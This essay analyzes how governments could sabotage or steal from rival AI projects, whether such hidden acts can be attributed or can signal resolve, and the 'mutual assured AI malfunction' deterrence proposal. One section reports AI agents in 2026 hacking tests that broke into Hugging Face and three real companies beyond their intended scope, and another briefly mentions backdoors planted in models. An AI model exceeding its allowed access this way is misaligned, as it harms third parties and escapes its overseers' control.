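The same symptom can have several causes. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents from one month in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 26 hung jobs, 21 were due to hardware or other infrastructure and 5 to engineers' code. Of 62 memory errors, 41 were due to code. The remaining four incidents, in which a job produced meaningless numbers, also had causes of both kinds. Their table of causes has no category for sabotage. If someone had deliberately altered the code, the incident would probably have been recorded as a code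 error unless an investigator had asked whether the engineer meant to do it. Published counts of accidental failures may therefore include a few deliberate ones.

Engineers also have little reason to investigate a failure thoroughly, because thousands of expensive chips sit idle while a run is down. ByteDance's system was built to remove any suspect machine and restart quickly, without first finding the exact cause. As a result, who or what caused the failure can remain unknown.

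These counts are a base rate for interruptions, most of which are short. Despite its 466 stops, the Llama 3 run did useful work more than 90% of the time and needed significant manual intervention only three times. ByteDance reached 97% on its 9,600-GPU run. An outage lasting weeks would be far outside this experience and would warrant a proper investigation. The counts are even less useful for judging a run that finishes but produces a disappointing model. That could result from a research team's bad choice, or from numerical errors and optimization difficulties, which the survey lists among the instabilities that a model's own complexity can cause.

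TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's claim that a doctoral intern interfered with an internal training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy about how it allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August. In October, after a report about the incident circulated on WeChat, it publicly confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. TechNode reported at the time that the company denied a rumor that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. In November, ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) described as an unusual sum to demand from an intern.

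ByteDance thus settled on a suspect within about two months of the first alleged act. This gives some hope that saboteurs can be identified, but the suspect was an insider, and a company can check which employees had access to a project. He repeatedly denied any involvement. The public learned of the case about three months after the alleged tampering ended, and even then the company's account of the damage differed from the rumors.

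### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an unknown attacker targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had stopped an attack by "an autonomous AI agent", a program that carries out tasks by itself. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agent it was. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They had broken into Hugging Face to achieve the goal of a hacking test they were taking.

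OpenAI hadn't known either. Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After the announcement on July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had been affected. On July 19, OpenAI discovered an attack on one of its own systems and began canceling the stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some that belonged to Hugging Face, and learned that they had already been canceled. OpenAI realized only then that it was looking at the same incident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* adds that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

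Some facts remained uncertain after OpenAI was identified. In a July 29 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside security experts to check its understanding of what the models had done, including inside its own network. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on July 30 Hugging Face corrected its account, having wrongly connected the maintainers of a hacking test called ExploitGym with the incident, and that some of the outside software involved belonged to an unidentified third party. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports released on August 26, a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had asked to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

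OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through the records of its own tests. It found that its models had broken into three real companies when they should have been attacking software built for the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week. Anthropic blamed the models' internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company it had hired to help with the tests. Anthropic told Irregular and the three companies on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

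| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the author was identified | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three companies | Some time before late July 2026 | Late July | Late July, by Anthropic itself | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From the weekend of July 11, 2026 | By July 16 | July 20, by OpenAI itself | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for the author |

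Hugging Face quickly noticed the attack on it but didn't know the author for about nine days. The three companies in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing before Anthropic reviewed its records, and they learned of the break-ins and their author at the same time, from Anthropic itself. Those intrusions might still be unknown if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted that review.

No government ordered these acts, so they aren't examples of state sabotage. A government that had planned an attack would have tried to hide its role, and would hardly have contacted the victim. The acts also weren't aimed at anyone's training run. But they show that an organization can carry out an attack that no person in it decided to make. On July 17, OpenAI could have denied in good faith that it had attacked Hugging Face. A government whose AI agents did the same to a rival's laboratory might sincerely issue a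 false denial, and its intelligence chiefs might not be able to correct it for days.

### When investigators do find the author

Authors are often easier to identify than these delays suggest. Anthropic traced the mass querying to named companies and, in one case, to individual researchers. ByteDance had a suspect within weeks of the alleged tampering. Governments and security companies track state hacking groups across many intrusions and share their findings. CSIS describes two groups that it links to Beijing, both of which presumably wanted to stay hidden. Volt Typhoon obtained lasting access to communications, energy, transportation and water systems, and Microsoft reported in 2025 that Silk Typhoon had tried to break into companies that supply information technology to other firms.

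An intelligence service may also have evidence that the victim lacks, such as an intercepted message or a report from an informant inside the program that ordered the act. A secret operation against a major AI developer would involve a number of people, any of whom might talk. A government with such evidence may be quite sure who was responsible but unable to show anyone why, since publishing the evidence could expose its source.

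It is hard to know how far these successes generalize. Investigators can only identify the author of an act that someone has discovered, so thefts that no one has noticed are missing from the statistics. The successful investigations also had unusually good evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI could search their own systems for the culprit's activity, and ByteDance was investigating its own staff. A foreign intelligence service that copied a set of weights once and kept them secret would leave much less evidence.

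Some attacks on an AI program are very hard to hide. A large training run needs a building full of chips and a steady supply of electricity, and people would notice an explosion at the building or its power equipment within minutes. Investigators would have wreckage, camera footage and perhaps radar tracks. Finding the culprit might still take time, and a failed transformer can look like an accident at first, but a missile strike leaves no doubt that somebody acted.

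A government that wants to delay a rival may have to choose between staying hidden and causing a long delay. Training software is designed to recover from small faults in minutes or hours, so one hidden fault causes very little delay. A saboteur could cause many faults, or spoil the model in a way that nobody notices until the training run is over, but repeated interference gives the engineers more chances to find a pattern. Destroying the data center would delay the rival by months, but everyone would know it was an attack. A thief who only wants a copy of the model doesn't face this choice, because the theft can succeed without being noticed.

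## Why does a visible move carry information, and what is lost when it is hidden?

A government that masses troops on a border to pressure its neighbor gains nothing until the neighbor sees the troops, concludes that war is likely and gives way. By contrast, a thief who copies a model's weights has the model whatever its owner believes. Signaling theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, explains when an act like massing troops should change what others believe. It also implies that most hidden acts will be poor signals or no signal at all.

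### Taking something and making someone give it up

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished the efficient application of force from "the exploitation of potential force", now usually called brute force and coercion. An army uses brute force when it storms a bridge and coercion when it gets the defenders to leave by threatening to shell them. Coercion depends on a choice by the other side, so Schelling treated most conflicts as bargaining. He compared war to a labor dispute, in which a strike may succeed without taking place.

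Stealing weights and secretly sabotaging a training run are acts of brute force. A saboteur who delays a rival's run by two months gains that time even if the rival's engineers blame a faulty chip, and he is better off if they do, because then nobody looks for him.

Coercion requires the victim to know what the attacker wants and to expect that complying will prevent further harm. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise to spare an enemy that complies. An anonymous saboteur has made no such promise. The victim might concede a good deal to avoid a second stall, but it doesn't know who caused the first one or what they want. Criminals who lock a company's files solve this with a ransom note, and since they only want money, the note needn't reveal who they are. A government that demanded an end to export controls on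 chips would have a harder time staying anonymous, because the demand could point to who made it.

In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make it do something. A government can leave a deterrent threat in place for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can put off complying forever. A demand that a rival shut down an AI project is compellent, so it needs a deadline, and an unexplained stall doesn't set one.

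### Why the cost matters

Any government can say that it is ready to fight, so saying it proves little. The political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory on this problem in 1970. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Jervis distinguished signals that a government can send easily from "indices". An index is evidence about the government's likely behavior that would take too much sacrifice to fake or is too much a part of what the government is. Snyder equates these with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match isn't exact, because an index need not be a message. For example, the electricity a data center draws is evidence of how much computing goes on there, even if its owner would rather hide it.

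*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) explains the usual view that costly acts add credibility because a state without resolve might not be willing to bear the cost. Suppose two governments want the same concession, and the rival will grant it if convinced that the government asking is resolved. The concession is worth 10 to the resolved government and 4 to the bluffer. If mobilizing costs 6, the resolved government gains 4 and the bluffer would lose 2, so only the resolved one mobilizes. If mobilizing costs 3, both would do it, and the rival learns nothing from it. A credible signal therefore has to cost more than the concession is worth to a bluffer, but not more than it is worth to a resolved government.

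Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to create such costs. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops, that they can't recover whether or not there is a war. Or they can tie their hands by making it more damaging to back down later. A president who publicly promises to defend an island will look weak at home if he then abandons it, a kind of penalty Fearon called an audience cost. A resolved leader doesn't expect to suffer this penalty because he intends to keep his promise, but a bluffer expects to suffer it if the other side calls his bluff.

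In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. If that were true of real governments, one such signal would be enough to show whether a rival was resolved. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, treated mobilization as both kinds of signal at once. It costs money whatever happens, and it also makes victory more likely if war comes, which makes fighting more attractive. Leaders can bluff in this model. Slantchev argued that Jervis and Fearon had dismissed mobilization as a useful signal because they considered only its financial cost. Both results come from mathematical models with simple assumptions, but Slantchev's is closer to what most people would expect, which is that mobilization is good evidence of resolve but not proof.

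RAND's games in the early 1960s offer some support. Averch and Lavin report that Red seemed willing to calm the crisis or withdraw once it was clear that Blue would accept very heavy losses to restore the previous situation. Blue often struggled to convince Red of this, partly because the two sides had equal strategic forces and partly because the rules restricted how they could communicate.

Hidden acts are poor signals by either of Fearon's methods, sinking costs or tying hands. Sabotaging a well-guarded laboratory may take years of work and use up a software flaw that the saboteur could have saved for a war. That is a sunk cost, but only the saboteur can see it. And an act that a government can disown does nothing to tie its hands. The main attraction of deniability is that the government keeps a freedom it would give up with a public promise. It can stop, or never mention the matter again,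 without anyone accusing it of backing down.

### What the other side has to know

A move that gives up or risks something can influence the other side only if they notice it, know who made it, have some idea of what was given up or risked, and connect it with a demand. A blockade around a disputed island meets all of these conditions almost automatically. A stalled training run may meet only the first, and even then the victim may not realize that someone caused the stall. The theft of model weights may not meet any of them.

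Strategists can forget that the other side has to notice a move. Slantchev writes in his lecture notes that a government can make a commitment credible by limiting its own choices in an observable and irreversible way. His example of how this can go wrong is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on Soviet soil. The device is irreversible, but the Soviets haven't told the Americans about it.

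The notes also use a small game to show how much visibility matters. Two players each decide whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, the result is a disaster worth −5 to each. Slantchev thinks the most reasonable prediction is that each player escalates with a probability of 20%. The chance of disaster is then 4%, and each player's average payoff is −0.2.

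Now suppose the second player can "burn the bridge", which means removing his own option of not escalating, and the first player sees him do it. The first player is certain to get −5 if he escalates and −1 if he doesn't, so he gives way. The second player gets 1 instead of −0.2.

Slantchev's numbers let us work out a case he doesn't, in which the second player burns the bridge in secret. The first player doesn't know the bridge is gone and still escalates 20% of the time. The second player always escalates, so he gets −5 in a fifth of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of −0.2. That is no better than before, and the chance of disaster has risen from 4% to 20%.

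A hidden gain in strength could be dangerous for a similar reason. A government that has secretly stolen a rival's best model may be more willing to risk a confrontation, while the rival keeps bargaining as if nothing had changed.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a victim can learn from different kinds of acts. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is resolved. It also thinks a resolved rival would have a 90% chance of mobilizing, and an unresolved one a 20% chance. It then sees the rival mobilize.

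Out of 100 such rivals, 30 are resolved, and 27 of those mobilize. The other 70 are unresolved, and 14 of those mobilize. Of the 41 that mobilize, 27 are resolved, so seeing a rival mobilize raises the estimated chance that it is resolved from 30% to 66%.

In a second case, the rival may secretly sabotage a training run instead of mobilizing. It acts with the same probabilities, and sabotage always stalls the run, but half of the runs that nobody sabotages also stall. Of the 30 resolved rivals, 27 commit sabotage, and half of the other 3 runs stall by chance, for 28.5 stalls. Of the 70 unresolved rivals, 14 commit sabotage, and half of the other 56 runs stall by chance, for 42 stalls. Resolved rivals therefore account for 28.5 of the 70.5 stalls, so a stall raises the estimated probability that the rival is resolved from 30% to only about 40%.

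The result depends heavily on how often runs stall by themselves:

| Chance that an unsabotaged run stalls | Estimate that the rival is resolved, after a stall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 32% |

If runs never stalled by accident, a stall would be as informative as a mobilization. The figures from Meta and ByteDance suggest that short interruptions belong near the bottom of the table and an outage of several weeks near the top. A saboteur who wanted the victim to draw conclusions would therefore have to cause a failure that didn't look like an accident, which would make the saboteur easier to catch. A second rival weakens the inference further, because it could have caused the stall without the first rival's involvement.

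After a stall in the 50% case, the victim should raise its estimate of the chance of sabotage from 41% to 58% (41 cases out of 70.5). It then has good reason to suspect an attack but has learned little about its rival's resolve. Whether a 58% chance of sabotage would justify retaliation is a separate question.

If a theft of weights leaves no trace, the victim sees the same thing whether or not the theft happened, so its estimate that the rival is resolved stays at 30%. But a government can learn from the absence of a mobilization, because only 3 of the 59 rivals that don't mobilize are resolved. If it sees no mobilization, its estimate falls to about 5%.

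The example assumes that an unresolved rival is as reluctant to commit sabotage as to mobilize, although sabotage probably costs less and the rival can deny it. A government might even choose sabotage because it isn't prepared to fight. If the unresolved rival commits sabotage with a probability of 0.6, a stall raises the estimate only to 34%. Even a full confession would raise it only to 39%, compared with 66% under the original assumption. So hiding the act is only part of the problem. Even when everyone knows who did it, an act is weak evidence of resolve if a bluffer is nearly as likely to commit it as a resolved government.

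The theory predicts that hidden acts can delay a rival, weaken it or take something from it, but are poor at showing resolve or conveying a demand. A government that wants to do both would have to give up some secrecy, for example by privately admitting the act to the victim. The prediction concerns what a rational victim should conclude, and a frightened government might see a demand in an accident.

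### People misread visible moves too

This account may make visible moves look clearer than they are. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has run a series of Top Secret games called DEGRE (Deterrence and Escalation Game and Review) with the Naval War College. Senior American officials play the United States against a team of experts on the adversary's country. *Communicating With the Enemy During a Conflict*, a National Interest article by the games' director and Adam Lowther, a specialist in nuclear deterrence, reports that teams frequently fail to send a message that the other side both receives and understands.

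Sometimes the other side misses a signal that was meant to be seen. In the article's example, a team openly readies its strategic bombers to show that it is willing to escalate, but its opponent doesn't notice in the confusion of the crisis. A team may also assume that its opponent can see whatever it could see itself, and so choose a subtle military effect that the opponent lacks the satellites or other intelligence to detect.

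Other messages arrive but don't have the intended effect. The adversary may interpret them through its own history and culture and respond in a way the sender didn't expect. Or it may understand a threat but not believe it, because of the sender's past behavior or a long-standing mistrust. If a team behaves just as its opponent predicted, the opponent may stop listening to its diplomatic messages and watch only what happens on the ground.

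Blue's players at RAND had worried about predictability decades earlier. According to Averch and Lavin, no issue divided the Blue teams more than whether to escalate in the smallest possible steps or in large jumps. Small steps would let Blue signal its intentions and test Red's at a low level of violence, and would give Red more chances to back down. But these steps would also form a pattern that Red could anticipate and counter.

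According to Averch and Lavin, when the RAND teams read a diplomatic note sent on its own as a sign of weakness, they were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. More discussion between the teams might have helped them tell which. Trager cites a 2003 result by Aumann and Hart that some information can come out only in a discussion, after the other side has revealed something of its own. A format that limits teams to a few formal notes may not allow that kind of exchange.

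A participant in the crisis games of the early 1960s, however, told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that Control typically gave the teams a lot of false information about each other to provoke them into more aggressive action, but that this rarely worked. He thought this was because senior American officials were cautious even in a game and expected the Soviets to be cautious too. In his experience, the players tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other side. That strategy depends on both sides knowing whose turn it is.

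The game reports are best taken as showing that intelligent players can misread a visible move, and in what ways. It is hard to tell from them how often officials would do so in a real crisis. The DEGRE games are classified, and their director gives no counts, so outsiders can't check what "frequently" means. People have also long disagreed about how much crisis games can teach. In 1964, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts inside RAND on the method's strengths and weaknesses. Levine had contributed to the games that Averch and Lavin described, and Jones had designed their procedures. RAND republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later*, and Levine thought the issues were still relevant then, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Averch and Lavin themselves called crisis games "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions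 on crisis phenomena".

In one respect, a visible signal that goes unnoticed misleads the other side more than a hidden act does. In the invented example, suppose the rival mobilizes, but the government misses it and is certain that it would have seen any mobilization. The government then lowers its estimate of the rival's resolve from 30% to about 5%, when it should have raised it to 66%. An undetected theft leaves the estimate at 30%. The DEGRE experience is therefore a serious warning to anyone who relies on signals, whether or not it is useful evidence about hidden acts.

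But misreading an act is a different problem from not knowing it happened. A government that has seen bombers on a runway may misread them, but it knows they are there and whose they are. It can ask about them over the hot line, and the other side, which wants to be understood, can explain or repeat the signal more clearly. The other side's later behavior gives further evidence of what the move meant. All of this can fail, and in a fast crisis there may not be time for it.

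When a training run stalls at a country's leading AI developer, the government doesn't know whether there is a rival's move to interpret. Studying the rival's history and culture more closely won't help if the cause was a faulty chip. The government could ask each rival whether it was responsible, but the innocent ones would say no, and the guilty one probably would too.

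## Can a hidden act still send a message?

In March 1969 American bombers began attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. The Nixon administration hid the raids from the American public, but Hanoi knew about them at once and had no doubt that the United States was responsible. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* cites the bombing as a sign that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce an enemy. Hidden acts make poor signals when the victim doesn't know who is responsible, but they may still send a message when the victim knows and only the public doesn't.

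### Covert wars that the other side can see

In 2017, Carson and Yarhi-Milo used case studies of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan to argue that governments can signal through secret operations. Political scientists had mostly treated secrecy as an alternative to signaling, and Hanni's *Intelligence and strategic communication* calls the 2017 work pioneering. Carson and Yarhi-Milo describe a political "backstage" where governments watch each other's secret operations and share enough habits to understand them.

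O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, sets out the reviewed article's three reasons why a covert intervention might convince a rival that a government is resolved. The intervention uses up money and weapons that the government can't get back. It also risks provoking the rival into escalating, a risk that a more cautious government would avoid. And if the policy has opponents at home, the leader takes a political risk that his domestic rivals might not take.

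O'Rourke found the article persuasive overall, but she argued that each of its reasons can also support the opposite conclusion. A covert intervention costs less than an open one, and nobody holds the government publicly to account for the money. Governments often choose secrecy to avoid escalation. A leader may also hide an operation because he fears it is unpopular, and he might then drop it as soon as it became public. She quoted the former CIA director Richard Helms, who said the purpose of covert action was that "these things did not explode in the President's face".

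Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the rival will judge a covert operation against what else the government could have done. If the government could easily have sent its army, the operation will look timid. If domestic politics or some other constraint ruled that out, the operation will look bold compared with diplomacy or doing nothing.

O'Rourke doubted that this condition often holds. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Washington ruled out open attacks on the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies because they might have started a third world war, so Moscow could see why the Americans were acting in secret. But in most of the other cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, Washington could have invaded but decided that the stakes were too low. Observers would have been right to take such an operation as evidence of limited interest.

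Sabotage of an AI project in a nuclear-armed country would resemble the operations against the Soviet bloc. Nobody would think a government timid for sabotaging an American data center instead of bombing it. But the sabotage would signal resolve only if a government that lacked resolve would have done nothing, and even a fairly cautious government might try a cheap hack.

O'Rourke also asked how anyone can tell that a covert operation is meant as a signal, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy, such as surprise or lower costs. She thought the case studies were sometimes nearly circular, because the main message of a covert intervention seemed to be that the government was willing to intervene covertly. Similarly, a developer that catches a foreign service in its network learns that this service will break into networks, but much less about whether the same government would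 fire a missile.

A hidden act can send a message only if the rival knows whose operation it is. This was rarely a problem in Angola or Afghanistan, because each superpower had one obvious suspect when its enemies received new weapons.

### Open secrets and private threats

Secrecy can also show a rival that a government wants to keep a conflict small. According to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, Carson's book *Secret Wars* argues that even enemies sometimes decline to acknowledge a covert intervention they both know about because both fear escalation. If the intervention stays out of public view, hawkish politicians and voters can't demand a response.

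His best-known case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew this, partly because they could hear Russian on the radio, but kept it from the public. By hiding its pilots, Moscow showed that it didn't want an open war with the United States, and Washington's silence showed much the same. The Americans could infer Soviet intentions from the secrecy only because they knew the pilots were Soviet.

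Such an arrangement also requires that whoever discovers the act can keep quiet about it. In Korea, the armed forces held most of the evidence. If someone attacked an AI developer, the company's engineers would probably find out first, followed by its security contractors and perhaps its customers. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible. A government that wanted to overlook a rival's sabotage might learn of it from the news, at the same time as voters who would want it to retaliate. A government could more easily keep quiet about an attack on a secret AI program that it ran itself.

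Threats can work in private for a related reason. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that a private threat can be as effective as a public one even though it is less credible. A public threat creates audience costs for the leader who makes it, but Kurizaki argued that it also makes giving in embarrassing for the other side's leader, who has an audience too.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the target loses 3 points by giving in, and another 4 at home if it gives in publicly. If it resists, it loses 10 if the threat is genuine and nothing if the threat is a bluff. The target should then give in to a public threat only if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the threat is genuine. For a private threat, the threshold is 30%. The sender loses some credibility by keeping the threat private, but the target also loses much less by complying.

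Kurizaki's argument does not apply to a saboteur who wants to stay anonymous. A private threat has a known sender and a stated demand, even if nobody else hears of it, while an unexplained failure in a data center has neither.

### A weapon that may stop working once the rival knows about it

Scholars of cyber operations mostly doubt that hacking is very useful for making threats. In a 2017 article comparing cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay concluded that cyberattacks are better used than threatened. A government can advertise its missiles because an enemy that knows about them still can't stop them, but an enemy that learns of a hole in its own network will close it.

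In 2017, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan tested cyber operations against the usual requirements for coercion and judged that such operations had only limited coercive power on their own. Ben Buchanan similarly argued in his 2020 book *The Hacker and the State* that governments gain more from using hacking to steal or disrupt something than from trying to signal with it.

Suppose a government has a secret way into a rival's training cluster that could delay the rival's next model by six months. It warns the rival without saying exactly how it would get in. If the warning gives the rival an 80% chance of finding and closing the hole, the expected delay falls from six months to 1.2. The government may be better off attacking without warning. It would get the delay, but the rival wouldn't learn how to avoid the next attack.

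Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this choice for secret military capabilities. They argued that a government should consider how well the rival could counter the capability after learning of it, and whether the government has a comparable one to fall back on. By that standard, a government should keep quiet about a single software flaw, which engineers might fix in a day. It has less to lose by pointing out that a data center depends on a few large transformers, because the owner can't replace or bury them quickly. The risk of hinting that it has an agent on the developer's staff is in between. The developer would start looking for the agent, but the search might take months and itself do some damage.

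A government can also rely on its reputation. If it has broken into many well-defended networks, a rival may assume, without being shown how, that it can break into another. This solves part of the problem, but the rival can't tell from a general reputation for hacking which of its own projects would provoke an attack.

### Threatening to sabotage a dash for superintelligence

The most prominent proposal to deter a rival by threatening sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to get superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field) on its own, its rivals will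 disable the project. The threatened acts range from covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. Every major power can expect this response, so none should make the attempt.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), splits the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. They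 are one analyst's rough guesses, but they show that the proposal could fail at any of several points.

For the threat to change American behavior before China acts, American leaders have to know that China can do serious damage and what would provoke China to do it. If China does act, they also have to recognize the damage as the penalty and not as bad luck.

The capability is the easiest thing to show. MAIM's supporters can reply to Gartzke and Lindsay that China needn't reveal any particular software flaw, because everyone can see that large data centers are fixed targets full of delicate equipment. Delaney notes that computing power is very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, but he also lists obvious countermeasures, such as underground data centers and training spread over many sites.

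RAND's Karl Mueller is less convinced that the United States is an easy target. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. He thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Both views may be right, since an attacker could ruin one company's training run while its competitors kept working.

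States can keep the threat believable by leaving their own projects exposed. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should want data centers to be remote, so that a rival could attack them with less loss of life. In Delaney's view, they should also not want projects to have the highest of RAND's five security levels, because rivals need to be able to see what a project is doing and reach it with cyberattacks. Mueller points out that this would be hard to arrange in a country where private companies own most of the infrastructure. Weaker security would also make attribution harder, since more actors could have carried out an attack.

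#### What would provoke an attack?

The trigger for sabotage is much harder to define. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but Delaney sees no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. AI that improves itself with little human help is often suggested as a red line, but a developer could approach it gradually. The United States could also make each training run slightly bigger than the last, so that no single run seemed worth a crisis.

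Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Delaney also argues that China could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

The analogy with the jets is weaker than it looks. A Russian pilot knows when he has crossed a border, and if someone shoots him down, Moscow knows that it happened and roughly why. A developer, however, might cross a Chinese red line without knowing it and blame its own software for the resulting setback.

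Stating the red line in advance has drawbacks too. Mueller writes that an explicit line makes a threat more credible but also shows opponents how far they can safely go. Leaders dislike commitments that leave them no room to maneuver. He adds that in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats of this kind. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little effect.

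In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes between a government that threatens force because a rival has broken a well-defined safety standard and one that attacks because no such standards exist and it fears what the rival is doing. Brundage favors a range of penalties, each with a clear trigger. He also suggests accounting for how companies and countries use their advanced chips, to limit how much computing power goes unexplained. Under such a system, a developer would at least know which rule it had broken. But governments would have to negotiate the rules first, and it isn't clear that rivals able to do that would still need sabotage.

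Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about checking compliance. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and inspectors who could tell them apart would also see commercial and military secrets. But they expect advances toward AGI to be fairly visible, because companies lead the work and want publicity. If so, China would probably notice a major American advance, though it might not be able to tell whether the purpose was a better product or military dominance. Vaynman and Volpe also expect any lead to be short and its size uncertain, which would give both governments less reason for drastic action.

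#### Would the victim recognize the penalty?

Delaney lists six kinds of attack in order of severity. The answers below are judgments about the typical case:

| Attack | Would the victim know that someone acted? | Would it know who? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a training run or data center | Perhaps not, if it looked like a fault | Often not at first |
| Unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables | Usually, after an inspection | Not if it went as planned |
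| Repeated assassinations of AI researchers | Yes, once there was a pattern | It would have suspects |
| Conventional missile strikes | Yes | Yes |
| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics | Yes | Almost certainly |

The attacks a cautious government would try first are also the hardest to recognize. This seriously weakens the idea that gradual escalation would communicate a red line. Washington might not realize that China had taken the first step, and might see the second as the start of an unprovoked campaign. Beijing could meanwhile conclude that the Americans had ignored two warnings.

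China could solve this by making the early attacks easy to trace, but it would then lose the protection that made them attractive. Mueller notes that retaliatory threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Once the victim can trace the attack, it can retaliate, and its government may feel obliged to. Mueller advises governments against clandestine preventive attacks unless they are confident the attacks are worthwhile and are ready for the consequences of exposure.

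MAIM could still slow AI development by brute force, since Delaney's second claim requires only that attacks delay the American project by six months. But brute force alone would give the United States no reason to stop trying.

A better argument for deterrence is that Washington doesn't have to identify the cause of each failure if it already believes that China would sabotage a dash for superintelligence. That belief might make the attempt look like a waste of money from the start. James Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection makes a similar point about cyberattacks on armed forces. A commander can't be sure whether the enemy has penetrated his systems, or whether a malfunction was caused by the enemy or by his own side. Fearon thinks that if both sides have this doubt, it could be a mild force for peace, because any complicated operation becomes riskier to start. A developer with the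 same doubt might hesitate to bet everything on one enormous training run. But the developer might also tighten security and build a second data center, and a general fear of sabotage gives it no reason to think that slowing down would make the attacks stop.

Delaney mentions a related tactic in which China plants hidden code in American models, or merely claims to have done so. Washington might then hesitate to use the models for military purposes. A false claim could work almost as well as a real backdoor, because a developer can't easily prove that a model has none. This would be a rare case in which a message about a hidden act works even if the act never took place. Such false claims might not work often, since others would soon stop believing a government that made them freely.

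Fearon's main argument is that AGI is very unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every way of delivering a bomb. A nuclear-armed country that lost the AGI race could therefore still resist invasion and answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have less reason to sabotage American data centers, and Americans have less reason to believe that they would. Mueller cautions that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than whether they are right, so a government convinced that it is about to lose everything might attack even if Fearon is correct.

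### Admitting or denying an act in private

A saboteur can send a message by telling the victim in confidence that it stopped the training run and will stop the next one of that size. The victim then knows who caused the failure, what the saboteur demands, and how to avoid another attack. Because the message is private, the victim could also give in without public embarrassment, as in Kurizaki's argument. Delaney notes that if the United States slowed down under pressure, it could attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns.

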